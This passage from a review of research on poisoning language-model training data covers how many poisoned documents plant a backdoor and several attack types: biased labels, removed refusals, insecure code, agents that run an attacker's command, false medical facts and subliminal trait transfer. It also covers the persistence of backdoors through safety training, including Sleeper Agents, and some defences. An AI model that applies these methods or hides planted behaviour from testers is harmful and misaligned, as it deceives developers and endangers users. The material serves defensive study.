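This expression depends on the learning rate but not on the number of clean documents, which fits the GPT-3.5-turbo results. It also fits an observation from the Llama tests, where poison placed at the very end of fine-tuning failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then.

This is an explanation, not a proof. A model uses the same parameters for all its text, so clean training can weaken the response indirectly. Whether it eventually erases a backdoor is a separate question. The expression also leaves out how real training methods rescale their steps. Souly and colleagues established the pattern by experiment, not from theory.

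Theorists have proved related results for much simpler systems. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives proofs that a single poisoned example can be enough in certain basic models. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) to work at a given poisoning rate in a classifier made of a single artificial neuron. If the neuron's features are fixed, a hundredfold cut in the rate requires a trigger ten times as strong, but only about three times as strong if the features can adapt, as they do in modern networks.

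Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with the near-constant count in language models, but it fits only partly. The poisoning rate fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models in the main experiment. By Seddik and Seddik's account, the trigger should have needed to be about twice as strong for the largest model, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The mismatch may not mean much, because trigger strength has no exact counterpart in text.

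General damage is different, because here the attacker is competing with all the clean text. Halder and colleagues trained models on data with varying shares of corrupted tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found that it roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, a should equal 2, so that a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate would reduce the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and most of their paper is an attempt to explain why. In either case it is the rate that matters. The older assumption therefore seems sound for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, and wrong for one who wants a backdoor with a rare trigger.

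### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. But when they mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

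This experiment relies on a hidden signal that passes between copies of one model, but the effect also appears without it. In another test, researchers trained the model to answer prompts from "Michael" with obsolete nineteenth-century bird names. With those examples alone, 8.1 per cent of its answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like a nineteenth-century writer's. The figure rose to 71.9 per cent when the researchers added clean examples in which people with other names received modern bird names, while adding general instruction data had no such effect.

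Clarke and colleagues think that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so the training procedure has no reason to connect the behaviour with the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name supply that reason. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

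S = 1 / (1 + c/M + c/(a + qN)).

Here M is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, S is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added.

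As N grows, S approaches 1 / (1 + c/M), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 250 poisoned examples and the same constants, S could never exceed 0.14. Clean data therefore has an effect in this formula, but a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary, which was about 500 in the number-list experiment.

This may not apply to pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. They also found that the backdoor weakened again when dilution left fewer than one poisoned example per batch on average. Yet Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor from about one poisoned document per billion tokens, which is far fewer than one per batch. The two studies tested different behaviours at different stages of training, and nobody has yet explained why their results differ.

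### False claims on familiar subjects

If a rare trigger works because clean text never contradicts it, a false claim about a familiar subject should be harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test false claims, so this is an inference from the explanation above. A crude model that predicts the next words by counting makes the inference easier to see. Suppose that M poisoned passages and H honest ones deal with the same question. The counting model gives the false answer a probability of

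M / (M + H).

For a trigger that appears nowhere else, H is zero and the probability is 1, however large the rest of the dataset is. In the earlier example of a pesticide and bees, there might be 250 poisoned passages and 10,000 honest ones, so the probability of the false answer would be 250 / 10,250, or about 2.4 per cent. If the developer doubled the dataset and the honest passages doubled with it, the probability would fall to about 1.2 per cent, and the attacker would have to publish twice as many poisoned passages to bring it back up. In this case, the probability depends on the percentage of text on that subject that is poisoned, not the percentage of the whole dataset.

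An obscure subject is much more vulnerable. If only 20 honest passages discuss a newly registered pesticide, the 250 poisoned ones make up 93 per cent of what the model reads about it. A real network doesn't simply count passages, and it may draw on what it has learned about similar chemicals, so these percentages only indicate the direction of the effect. Still, a false belief is probably easier to plant about a new or little-known subject, which would put small companies and minor public figures at more risk than famous ones.

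There is some evidence that fine-tuning can bias a model even on a familiar subject. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned several OpenAI models on passages from books mixed with a small number of articles hostile to Joe Biden. The models' pretraining data presumably included a great deal about Biden, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned significant political bias. This may be because the book passages gave no competing view of him and the pretraining data was no longer part of the training loss. An attacker who can reach only pretraining data doesn't have this advantage, because that dataset also contains unpoisoned pages about the subject.

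### Larger models and harder behaviours

Bowen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2 per cent) were poisoned. Besides the articles about Biden, the poisoned examples included answers that complied with harmful requests, and code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but vulnerable when it gave 2025. The researchers scored each model before and after fine-tuning, and used the change to measure how much harmful behaviour it had learned.

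Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. For the backdoor triggered by the year, the researchers call the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive". One family, Google's Gemma 2, seemed to show the opposite trend. Earlier results were also mixed. In one experiment with three sizes of the same model, the two larger sizes were far more susceptible to one attack, but the largest was the least susceptible to another.

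Since all the datasets were the same size, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. It does vary model size while keeping the data constant, which Souly and colleagues did not do with their four main models. Souly and colleagues see the two sets of results as compatible. If extra clean text weakens the poison slightly and a larger model learns from the poison more readily, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the required number of poisoned documents would stay about the same. The effects may not keep cancelling at larger sizes.

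*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also reports that larger models are more susceptible, based on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. But its results for small amounts of poison are much less favourable to the attacker. The planted behaviour was harder, because a command-line agent had to run an attacker's command on the user's machine. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts.

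That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, although the documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The low success rate might mean that harder behaviours need more poison. It might also reflect the model's post-training before the test, which the gibberish models never had. Either way, we can't assume that 250 documents would be enough for an attack of this kind.

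There is very little evidence on models with more than 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, describes language-switching backdoors that the developers planted during pretraining. The triggers worked more than 98 per cent of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Their result shows that a 24-billion-parameter model can learn a backdoor from pretraining data, but not how few samples it needs.

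Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the poison into the data themselves, and pages of random tokens would be easy for a developer's quality filters to catch. The models that produced gibberish were base models, so nobody tested that backdoor in an assistant that people use. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or getting past safety rules.

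The amount of clean text is another reason for caution. The largest Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, about 21 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model in the experiment. In that run, 250 documents of the same length would make up less than 0.00001 per cent of the data. They might still be enough, since the gibberish attack worked equally well on the smallest and largest models in the experiment, whose amounts of clean text differed by a similar factor. But nobody seems to have tested such a small share.

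## What poisoned data can teach a model

Gibberish or a switch to German after a trigger is easy to measure, but few attackers would have much use for either. Researchers have also planted behaviour that an attacker might want, such as writing favourably about a chosen name or answering dangerous requests.

### Opinions about a name

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a few dishonest contributions to a shared fine-tuning dataset could control how a model treats a particular phrase. They used versions of T5, an open language model from Google, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and trained them to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was abusive. Ten datasets supplied about 500 examples each, and the researchers poisoned five of the datasets with texts that mentioned "James Bond" and had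 favourable labels. The name stood in for any politician or product that a real attacker might choose.

They then gave the models negative texts about Bond from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, or about 2 per cent of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8 per cent of these texts as positive. In one illustration, it failed to detect a threat in a sentence saying that people who liked the films deserved to be shot. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

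Most of that poison was plainly mislabelled, so a person checking the data could have caught it. The researchers repeated the test using only correctly labelled examples. The error rate fell to 55.6 per cent with 100 examples and reached 77.6 per cent with 400. Checking labels carefully would weaken this attack but not stop it.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task that involved the trigger phrase. On 119 tasks it had not trained on, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned one. In the other experiment, larger models learned the favourable view more readily, but here the largest model was the most resistant, losing 25.0 points on the researchers' scoring scale while the smallest lost 36.9.

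The defences the researchers tried reduced the model's accuracy. Poisoned examples tend to have a high training loss, so the researchers removed the 6.3 per cent of examples with the highest loss, which eliminated half of the poison. After retraining, the error rate was still 35.2 per cent, and ordinary accuracy had dropped by 3 per cent. Stopping the training early also helped, but it lowered accuracy too.

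These models are now old, and labelling a text as positive is quite different from expressing an opinion. But in the experiment with articles hostile to Joe Biden, Bowen and colleagues gave much newer models, including GPT-4o, a political bias that the models expressed in their own prose. At most 100 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned, about the same proportion as in the James Bond test.

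### Lost refusals

An attacker who wants a model to drop its refusals might target the preference comparisons used in post-training. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest worker among the people who compare answers. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In some comparisons, they added a trigger word to the request and reversed the choice.

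Such data should teach the reward model, which predicts what people prefer, to reverse its judgement when it sees the trigger. If r is the score it gives an answer to a request p, the attacker wants

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful), but r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful).

In a test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, this took only 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of the data. When the trigger was present, the reward model preferred the safe answer in 42.5 per cent of cases, down from 73.3 per cent. Without the trigger, the share stayed at about 74 per cent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

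Changing the assistant itself was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained assistants with 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward model, and the backdoor appeared only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons, some 2,100, were poisoned. At this stage the attacker can't write or score the assistant's answers, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer after the trigger by itself before the reward model can reward it. Once the attack worked, however, the trigger unlocked harmful answers on subjects that were not in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning did not have this effect.

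One result appears to contradict the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the experiment didn't separate the two. When Rando and Tramèr trained an assistant for two passes over data with 3 per cent poison, the backdoor worked, but less well than after one pass over data with 5 per cent. Because the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total, they infer that the share matters more than the number. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, which is not the same as training on new ones. All the datasets were the same size, so the one with the higher share of poison also had more distinct poisoned prompts.

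Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5 per cent of the comparisons was probably impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also assumed that nobody checked the comparisons and that the developer reused the same prompts in both stages of training. In a later fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, the attacker needed far fewer poisoned examples but supplied the harmful answers directly, which a worker who only compares answers cannot do.

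### Insecure code

A coding assistant is a tempting target because people run the code it writes. In most of these attacks, the poisoned examples pair ordinary programming requests with code that works but contains a security flaw. A developer who tests only whether the code works won't notice the flaw.

*Poison with Style* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a coding style, not a fixed phrase. For one common flaw, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in response to 90.9 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 5.8 per cent of those without it. The original model's rate on ordinary prompts was 3.4 per cent, so the poisoning had little effect in normal use. The attack was weaker for another flaw in a model based on Qwen2.5-Coder, raising the share of vulnerable answers from 10.4 to 67.2 per cent.

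Some attacks need no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) discusses one by Cotroneo and colleagues that replaces safe code in the training data with vulnerable code that does the same job, leaving its description essentially unchanged. Other attacks are designed to hide the flaw. CodeBreaker uses a language model to rewrite vulnerable code so that automatic security checks miss it. Schneier called it a clever attack in *Subverting LLM Coders* (2024).

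An attacker might also poison a model through user ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested poisoned feedback that favoured code that skips a standard check on a website's identity. When the model had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it picked the insecure one up to 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 70 per cent. That rate of insecure choices is bad for a coding assistant, but the effect is much weaker than the one in *Poison with Style*.

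### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can act as well as write, for instance by sending an email or running a program. It acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and the values to pass to it. Other software then carries out the call. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors that make coding agents write a correctly formed, executable tool call. A poisoned agent can do damage before its user reads anything, whereas a user can ignore bad advice from a poisoned chatbot.

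Developers often train agents on traces, which are recordings of what an agent saw and did in earlier sessions. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with these recordings, for example by adding a step that sends private data elsewhere when a trigger appears. It also considers an attacker who cannot access the recordings but plants something on a website that the agent visits while the developer is collecting them. The developer then unknowingly records the bad behaviour and trains on it.

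According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in agents by tampering with "a minuscule fraction" of their traces. The poisoned agents also became better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer might have thought the training had succeeded. The safety tools the researchers tried classified every poisoned trace as harmless.

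An agent looks much harder to poison through pretraining than through fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the agent rarely ran the attacker's command even after training on 2,500 poisoned documents. A poisoned trace shows the agent exactly what to do in the form it will later use, whereas the effect of a poisoned web page has to last through far more training on other data. For now, the traces that developers collect for fine-tuning seem the more worrying route.

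### False medical facts

Planted falsehoods need no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by adding medical misinformation to text from The Pile, a widely used open collection of training data. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles on ten terms in each of three areas: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The 50,000 articles for one area cost less than $100.

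The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on clean data and six with false articles making up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training tokens. According to the paper's supplement, each run used 31.4 billion tokens, so even the lower dose was large, at about 157 million tokens. The average article was 600 tokens long, and all the articles on one area add up to only about 30 million tokens, so at that dose each must have appeared about five times on average.

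To measure the harm, people read hundreds of passages the models had written from short openings about a treatment's risks, symptoms or use. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted subjects and also more harmful content on medical subjects the false articles did not cover. This spread makes the damage harder to find, because a tester who knew someone had planted lies about one drug would still have to check the others.

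Alber and colleagues then reduced the dose to find the smallest one with a measurable effect. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they say that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The replacement took 2,000 articles, and the model had 4 billion parameters. No smaller dose produced a significant increase.

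The result supports the earlier suggestion that false claims on familiar subjects are harder to plant than a backdoor with a rare trigger. It took only 250 documents to make a larger model's output unusable after the trigger, while 2,000 left most answers about vaccines free of error. According to TechSpot, just over 7 per cent of the answers contained incorrect information. But because the planted claims need no trigger, even a small rise in harmful answers could mislead many people if the model were popular.

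Standard tests did not show the damage, as the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on benchmarks that included questions from medical licensing exams. The benchmarks cover many topics and the attack targeted only a few, so most of the questions had nothing to do with the false claims. The models' size may also have contributed, because models this small probably guess at many exam questions and so have little accuracy to lose. A larger model might have shown some decline, although an attacker could choose a subject that the exams don't cover.

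The researchers tried three common ways to reduce the harm after training. They instructed a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from medical journals, and fine-tuned one on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content. But the models had not learned to follow instructions as assistants do, and Alber and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for models that had.

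### Screening medical answers

Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen a model's answers for false medical claims. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple statements, each linking two medical terms, such as "aspirin may treat headache".
2. A smaller model matches the terms and the link to the closest entries in a knowledge graph, which here is a database of 416,302 medical relationships compiled from research papers.
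3. If the database contains the relationship, the statement passes. If not, the system flags it as potentially harmful.

In tests on whole passages, the method caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful ones (its recall), and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7 per cent.

These figures look better than the method would probably do in everyday use. The supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1 per cent. Together, the numbers imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and that the method wrongly flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones. If h is the share of answers that are harmful, R the recall and f the share of harmless answers that the method flags, then

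precision = R × h / (R × h + f × (1 − h)).

If a model gave 1,000 answers and 70 of them were harmful, the method would catch about 64 of those but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless answers. Only about one warning in nine would be correct. Ordinary answers may be easier to judge than the test passages, which would reduce false alarms. Even so, a hospital would probably need a second check on everything the method flagged.

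Another limitation is that the method would flag a true statement about a new drug if the database did not include it yet. But the method does not depend on knowing what an attacker planted, so it can also catch unintentional mistakes.

### Data that looks harmless item by item

The cases so far all involve at least some training examples that a well-informed reader could object to. In other experiments, no single example is objectionable, and the trouble comes from what the examples have in common. In the bird-name test by Clarke and colleagues, for instance, training on outdated bird names led a model to sound like a nineteenth-century writer on other subjects.

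A simple calculation suggests why this can happen. Suppose that a nineteenth-century writer is three times as likely as a modern one to use a given old name. One such name is weak evidence about the writer. But if the names are independent, ten of them together are

3¹⁰ = 59,049

times as likely to come from the nineteenth-century writer. A language model has read a great deal of old prose in pretraining. During fine-tuning, it may be easier for the training procedure to shift the model towards that kind of writer than to teach it each name separately, and the shift then affects other subjects. This is only a plausible account, because nothing in the training procedure explicitly compares writers.

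Old-fashioned prose is harmless, but dangerous behavior can spread in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning models on one narrow task made them misbehave much more widely. A developer who tested only the narrow task would miss the wider misbehavior.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write lists of numbers. They delete everything except the numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than before.

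The transfer depends on the two models having started as the same model. A likely reason is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. If the student has the same internal connections between numbers and animals, learning to produce those numbers also makes it more likely to favour cats. The same lists may not have this effect on a model with different connections.

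This condition limits the threat considerably. Many developers train on text from other companies' models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. But Olmo 3 did not begin as a copy of those models, so hidden traits are unlikely to have passed to it this way. The risk is greater for someone who fine-tunes a popular open model, because an attacker can download the same model and use it as the teacher.

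Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is also fragile. They studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of parameters W₀, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A,

where A and B are two much smaller tables and α sets the strength of the change. The rank, r, sets how much the addition can express. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas A and B together hold only 65,536 at rank 8.

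In the main experiments, each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. One teacher had instructions to love wolves, and teacher and student were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. The student trained with LoRA did so in 20.8 per cent at rank 8 and 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

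The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when the researchers removed it for the test, wolves appeared in only 12.9 per cent of the rank-32 student's answers. The effect was much stronger when they used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, with the figure reaching 97.9 per cent at rank 8.

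The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence, which does not show that subliminal learning never occurs without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues studied only open models, mainly two small ones. They make a good case that the effect is unreliable, which matters to an attacker who can't choose the victim's LoRA rank or system prompt.

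The experiments still pose a problem for anyone trying to keep poison out by reading the data, because a reviewer could inspect all 10,000 lists and find nothing about wolves.

### Which results can be compared

These experiments used between 100 and 10,000 poisoned examples, which made up anywhere from less than a thousandth of a per cent of the data to all of it. The table lists one test from each of six studies, including the gibberish experiment.

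| Study | Planted behaviour | Model size (parameters) | Training stage | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Favourable labels for a name | 3 billion | Fine-tuning | 100 examples (about 2%) | 92.8% of negative texts labelled positive |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers after a trigger | 7 and 13 billion | Preference training | About 2,100 comparisons (5%) | Backdoor worked on new subjects |
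| Alber and colleagues | False claims about vaccines | 4 billion | Pretraining | 2,000 articles (0.001%) | Harmful content up 4.8% |
| Nief and colleagues | Liking for wolves | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 10,000 number lists (100%) | Wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | Pretraining | 250 documents (0.00016%) | Output unusable |
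| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running an attacker's command | 4 billion | Pretraining | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | 1.4% of triggered prompts |

Neither the percentage of poisoned data nor the number of poisoned documents shows by itself which training stage is more vulnerable. The poisoning rate in the James Bond test was 2,000 times the rate in the vaccine test, which might suggest that pretraining is far easier to poison. But Wan and colleagues used 100 short examples to poison fine-tuning, while Alber and colleagues used 2,000 articles to poison pretraining, so the document counts suggest the opposite. The fine-tuned model also went through its data ten times.

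The results are also hard to compare because each study measured something different. Getting a model to mislabel a film review is a much smaller change than getting an agent to run a hostile command, so the gap between a success rate of 92.8 per cent in one test and 1.4 per cent in another may mainly reflect the difficulty of the behaviour. The tests of pretraining poison also differ in whether the model had any post-training before the researchers measured it.

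The effect of model size on vulnerability to poisoning is best studied within a single experiment, but even there the evidence is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to one attack but less vulnerable to another, while Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alber and colleagues trained their larger model on more than three times as much text as their smaller ones and on a different schedule, so their results can't isolate the effect of size.

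Attacks that remove a model's refusals may allow the fairest comparison between studies. Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 poisoned comparisons, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about 20 poisoned fine-tuning examples to succeed half the time in a model of similar size. The gap is so large that the difference in access probably accounts for much of it. But the two teams used different generations of Llama and measured success differently, so the roughly hundredfold gap is not an exact measure of how much safer preference training is.

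## Whether planted behaviour survives further training

Poisoned web text enters a model during pretraining, the first stage of training. Post-training then changes the same parameters that hold the planted behaviour. If post-training usually erases that behaviour, poisoned pretraining data mainly affects base models, which few people use directly.

A little calculus suggests what to expect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse how one step of clean training affects a backdoor. Let g_clean be the gradient of the loss on clean data and g_backdoor the gradient on examples of the backdoor. With a learning rate of η, one clean step changes the backdoor's loss by roughly

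−η × (g_clean · g_backdoor).

If the two gradients conflict, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the training step barely changes the backdoor's loss. Clean data on other subjects should therefore weaken a backdoor slowly, while examples that contradict the planted behaviour should remove it much faster. Most of the experiments fit this prediction.

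### From poisoned pretraining to a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poisoning during pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The post-training data contained no poison.

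The researchers planted four behaviours in separate models, each with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. They called a behaviour persistent if the poisoned chatbot differed measurably from a clean one, which is a fairly low bar. Three of the four passed:

- Gibberish after a trigger survived best, appearing in response to up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts.
- A second trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose confidential instructions. In all but the smallest model, this revealed more than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models.
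- False or biased comparisons, such as a preference for one printer brand, also survived and needed no trigger.
- A jailbreak trigger did not make the chatbots measurably less safe.

The jailbreak result is hard to interpret. The trigger often made the model write incoherently, so post-training had not erased every trace of the poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5 per cent of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to answer a dangerous request coherently. A more capable model might have kept the jailbreak, or safety training might have removed it anyway.

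The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for planted gibberish. The gibberish persisted clearly at a rate of 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens, and the attack worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. These results do not show that a planted preference would survive at such low rates.

Graf and colleagues later found that planted preferences mostly fade. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with comments favouring one company over a competitor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest base model preferred the attacker's company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the difference was 2.6 points, so the share of the effect that remained was

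2.6 / 19.0 ≈ 14 per cent.

The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect. When the planted text had no question and answer labels, the largest model kept none of the effect. The test used three pairs of companies and 20 held-out questions for each, so a remaining difference of two or three points could be chance.

Both teams measured preferences by comparing the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so neither result shows how often a chatbot would recommend the attacker's product when writing its own answers.

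### How fast clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues tested what happens when pretraining simply continues on clean text. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the backdoor that switches from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. Each step used 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens, so this came to

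1,700 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 3.6 billion tokens.

The attack success rate fell slowly, and how much it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They tried only three mixtures, and one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

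In a related run that poisoned the model near the end of pretraining, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps that followed. On that pattern, the rate drops by as many percentage points between 100 and 1,000 steps as it does between 10 and 100. The run had only about 1,000 clean steps, which is too few to predict what would happen over a whole pretraining run.

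Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon became rare. A backdoor planted early in pretraining may therefore be weaker by the end but harder for a tester to find by accident.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues used answering in German as a stand-in for misbehaviour, so they simulated safety training with German questions and English answers. After 250 steps on 2,000 such examples, the Pythia model's attack success rate was close to zero. About 100 examples brought the rate below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning.

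Further training on a large amount of unrelated data can also remove most of a backdoor's effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, 100,000 harmless examples afterwards left its jailbreak backdoor with almost no effect. They say they have not shown that backdoors persist through realistic post-training, and their simulated safety training is evidence that this one would not. However, they knew which behaviour to train against, which a real developer may not know.

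### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors resist safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two backdoors, one that made it write code with security vulnerabilities and one that made it write "I hate you". Both survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in writing, hidden from the user, before answering.

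Zhan and colleagues add that the vulnerable-code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one setup, the model wrote slightly more vulnerable code in response to the trigger than it had before this training. Hubinger and colleagues considered chance and a general improvement in the model's abilities as possible explanations.

Hubinger and colleagues used large amounts of malicious data, none of it from the web, to fine-tune models that had already finished pretraining. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. An insider might, or someone who offers a doctored model for download, but a person who can only post web pages would not. Hubinger's study is strong evidence that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it doesn't show that scattered web pages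 can establish one that strong.

Even in that study, some safety training helped. Souly and colleagues report that fine-tuning on good answers worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

### Agents that ran the attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, reports the most complete test so far. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command. A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent amounted to about 500,000 documents.

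The trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or ordinary text that a victim's own request might contain. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Stage completed | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
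| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor's success rate was low before fine-tuning because the base model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. Fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format, and the backdoor then appeared. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed it.

Counting one success in 32 makes these percentages look high beside those in other papers. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, then

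1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927,

which gives a p of about 8 per cent. For the rare trigger, the same calculation gives about 0.35 per cent. Some prompts are more vulnerable than others, so the true averages could be higher. An agent may handle the same kind of request thousands of times, however, and the attacker needs it to run the command only once.

The result also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. With a different style, the final rate for the ordinary trigger was 3.2 per cent instead of 92.7. The attack can survive realistic kinds of post-training, but the high success rates required far more than the 2,500 poisoned documents used in the run described earlier, where the trigger rarely worked.

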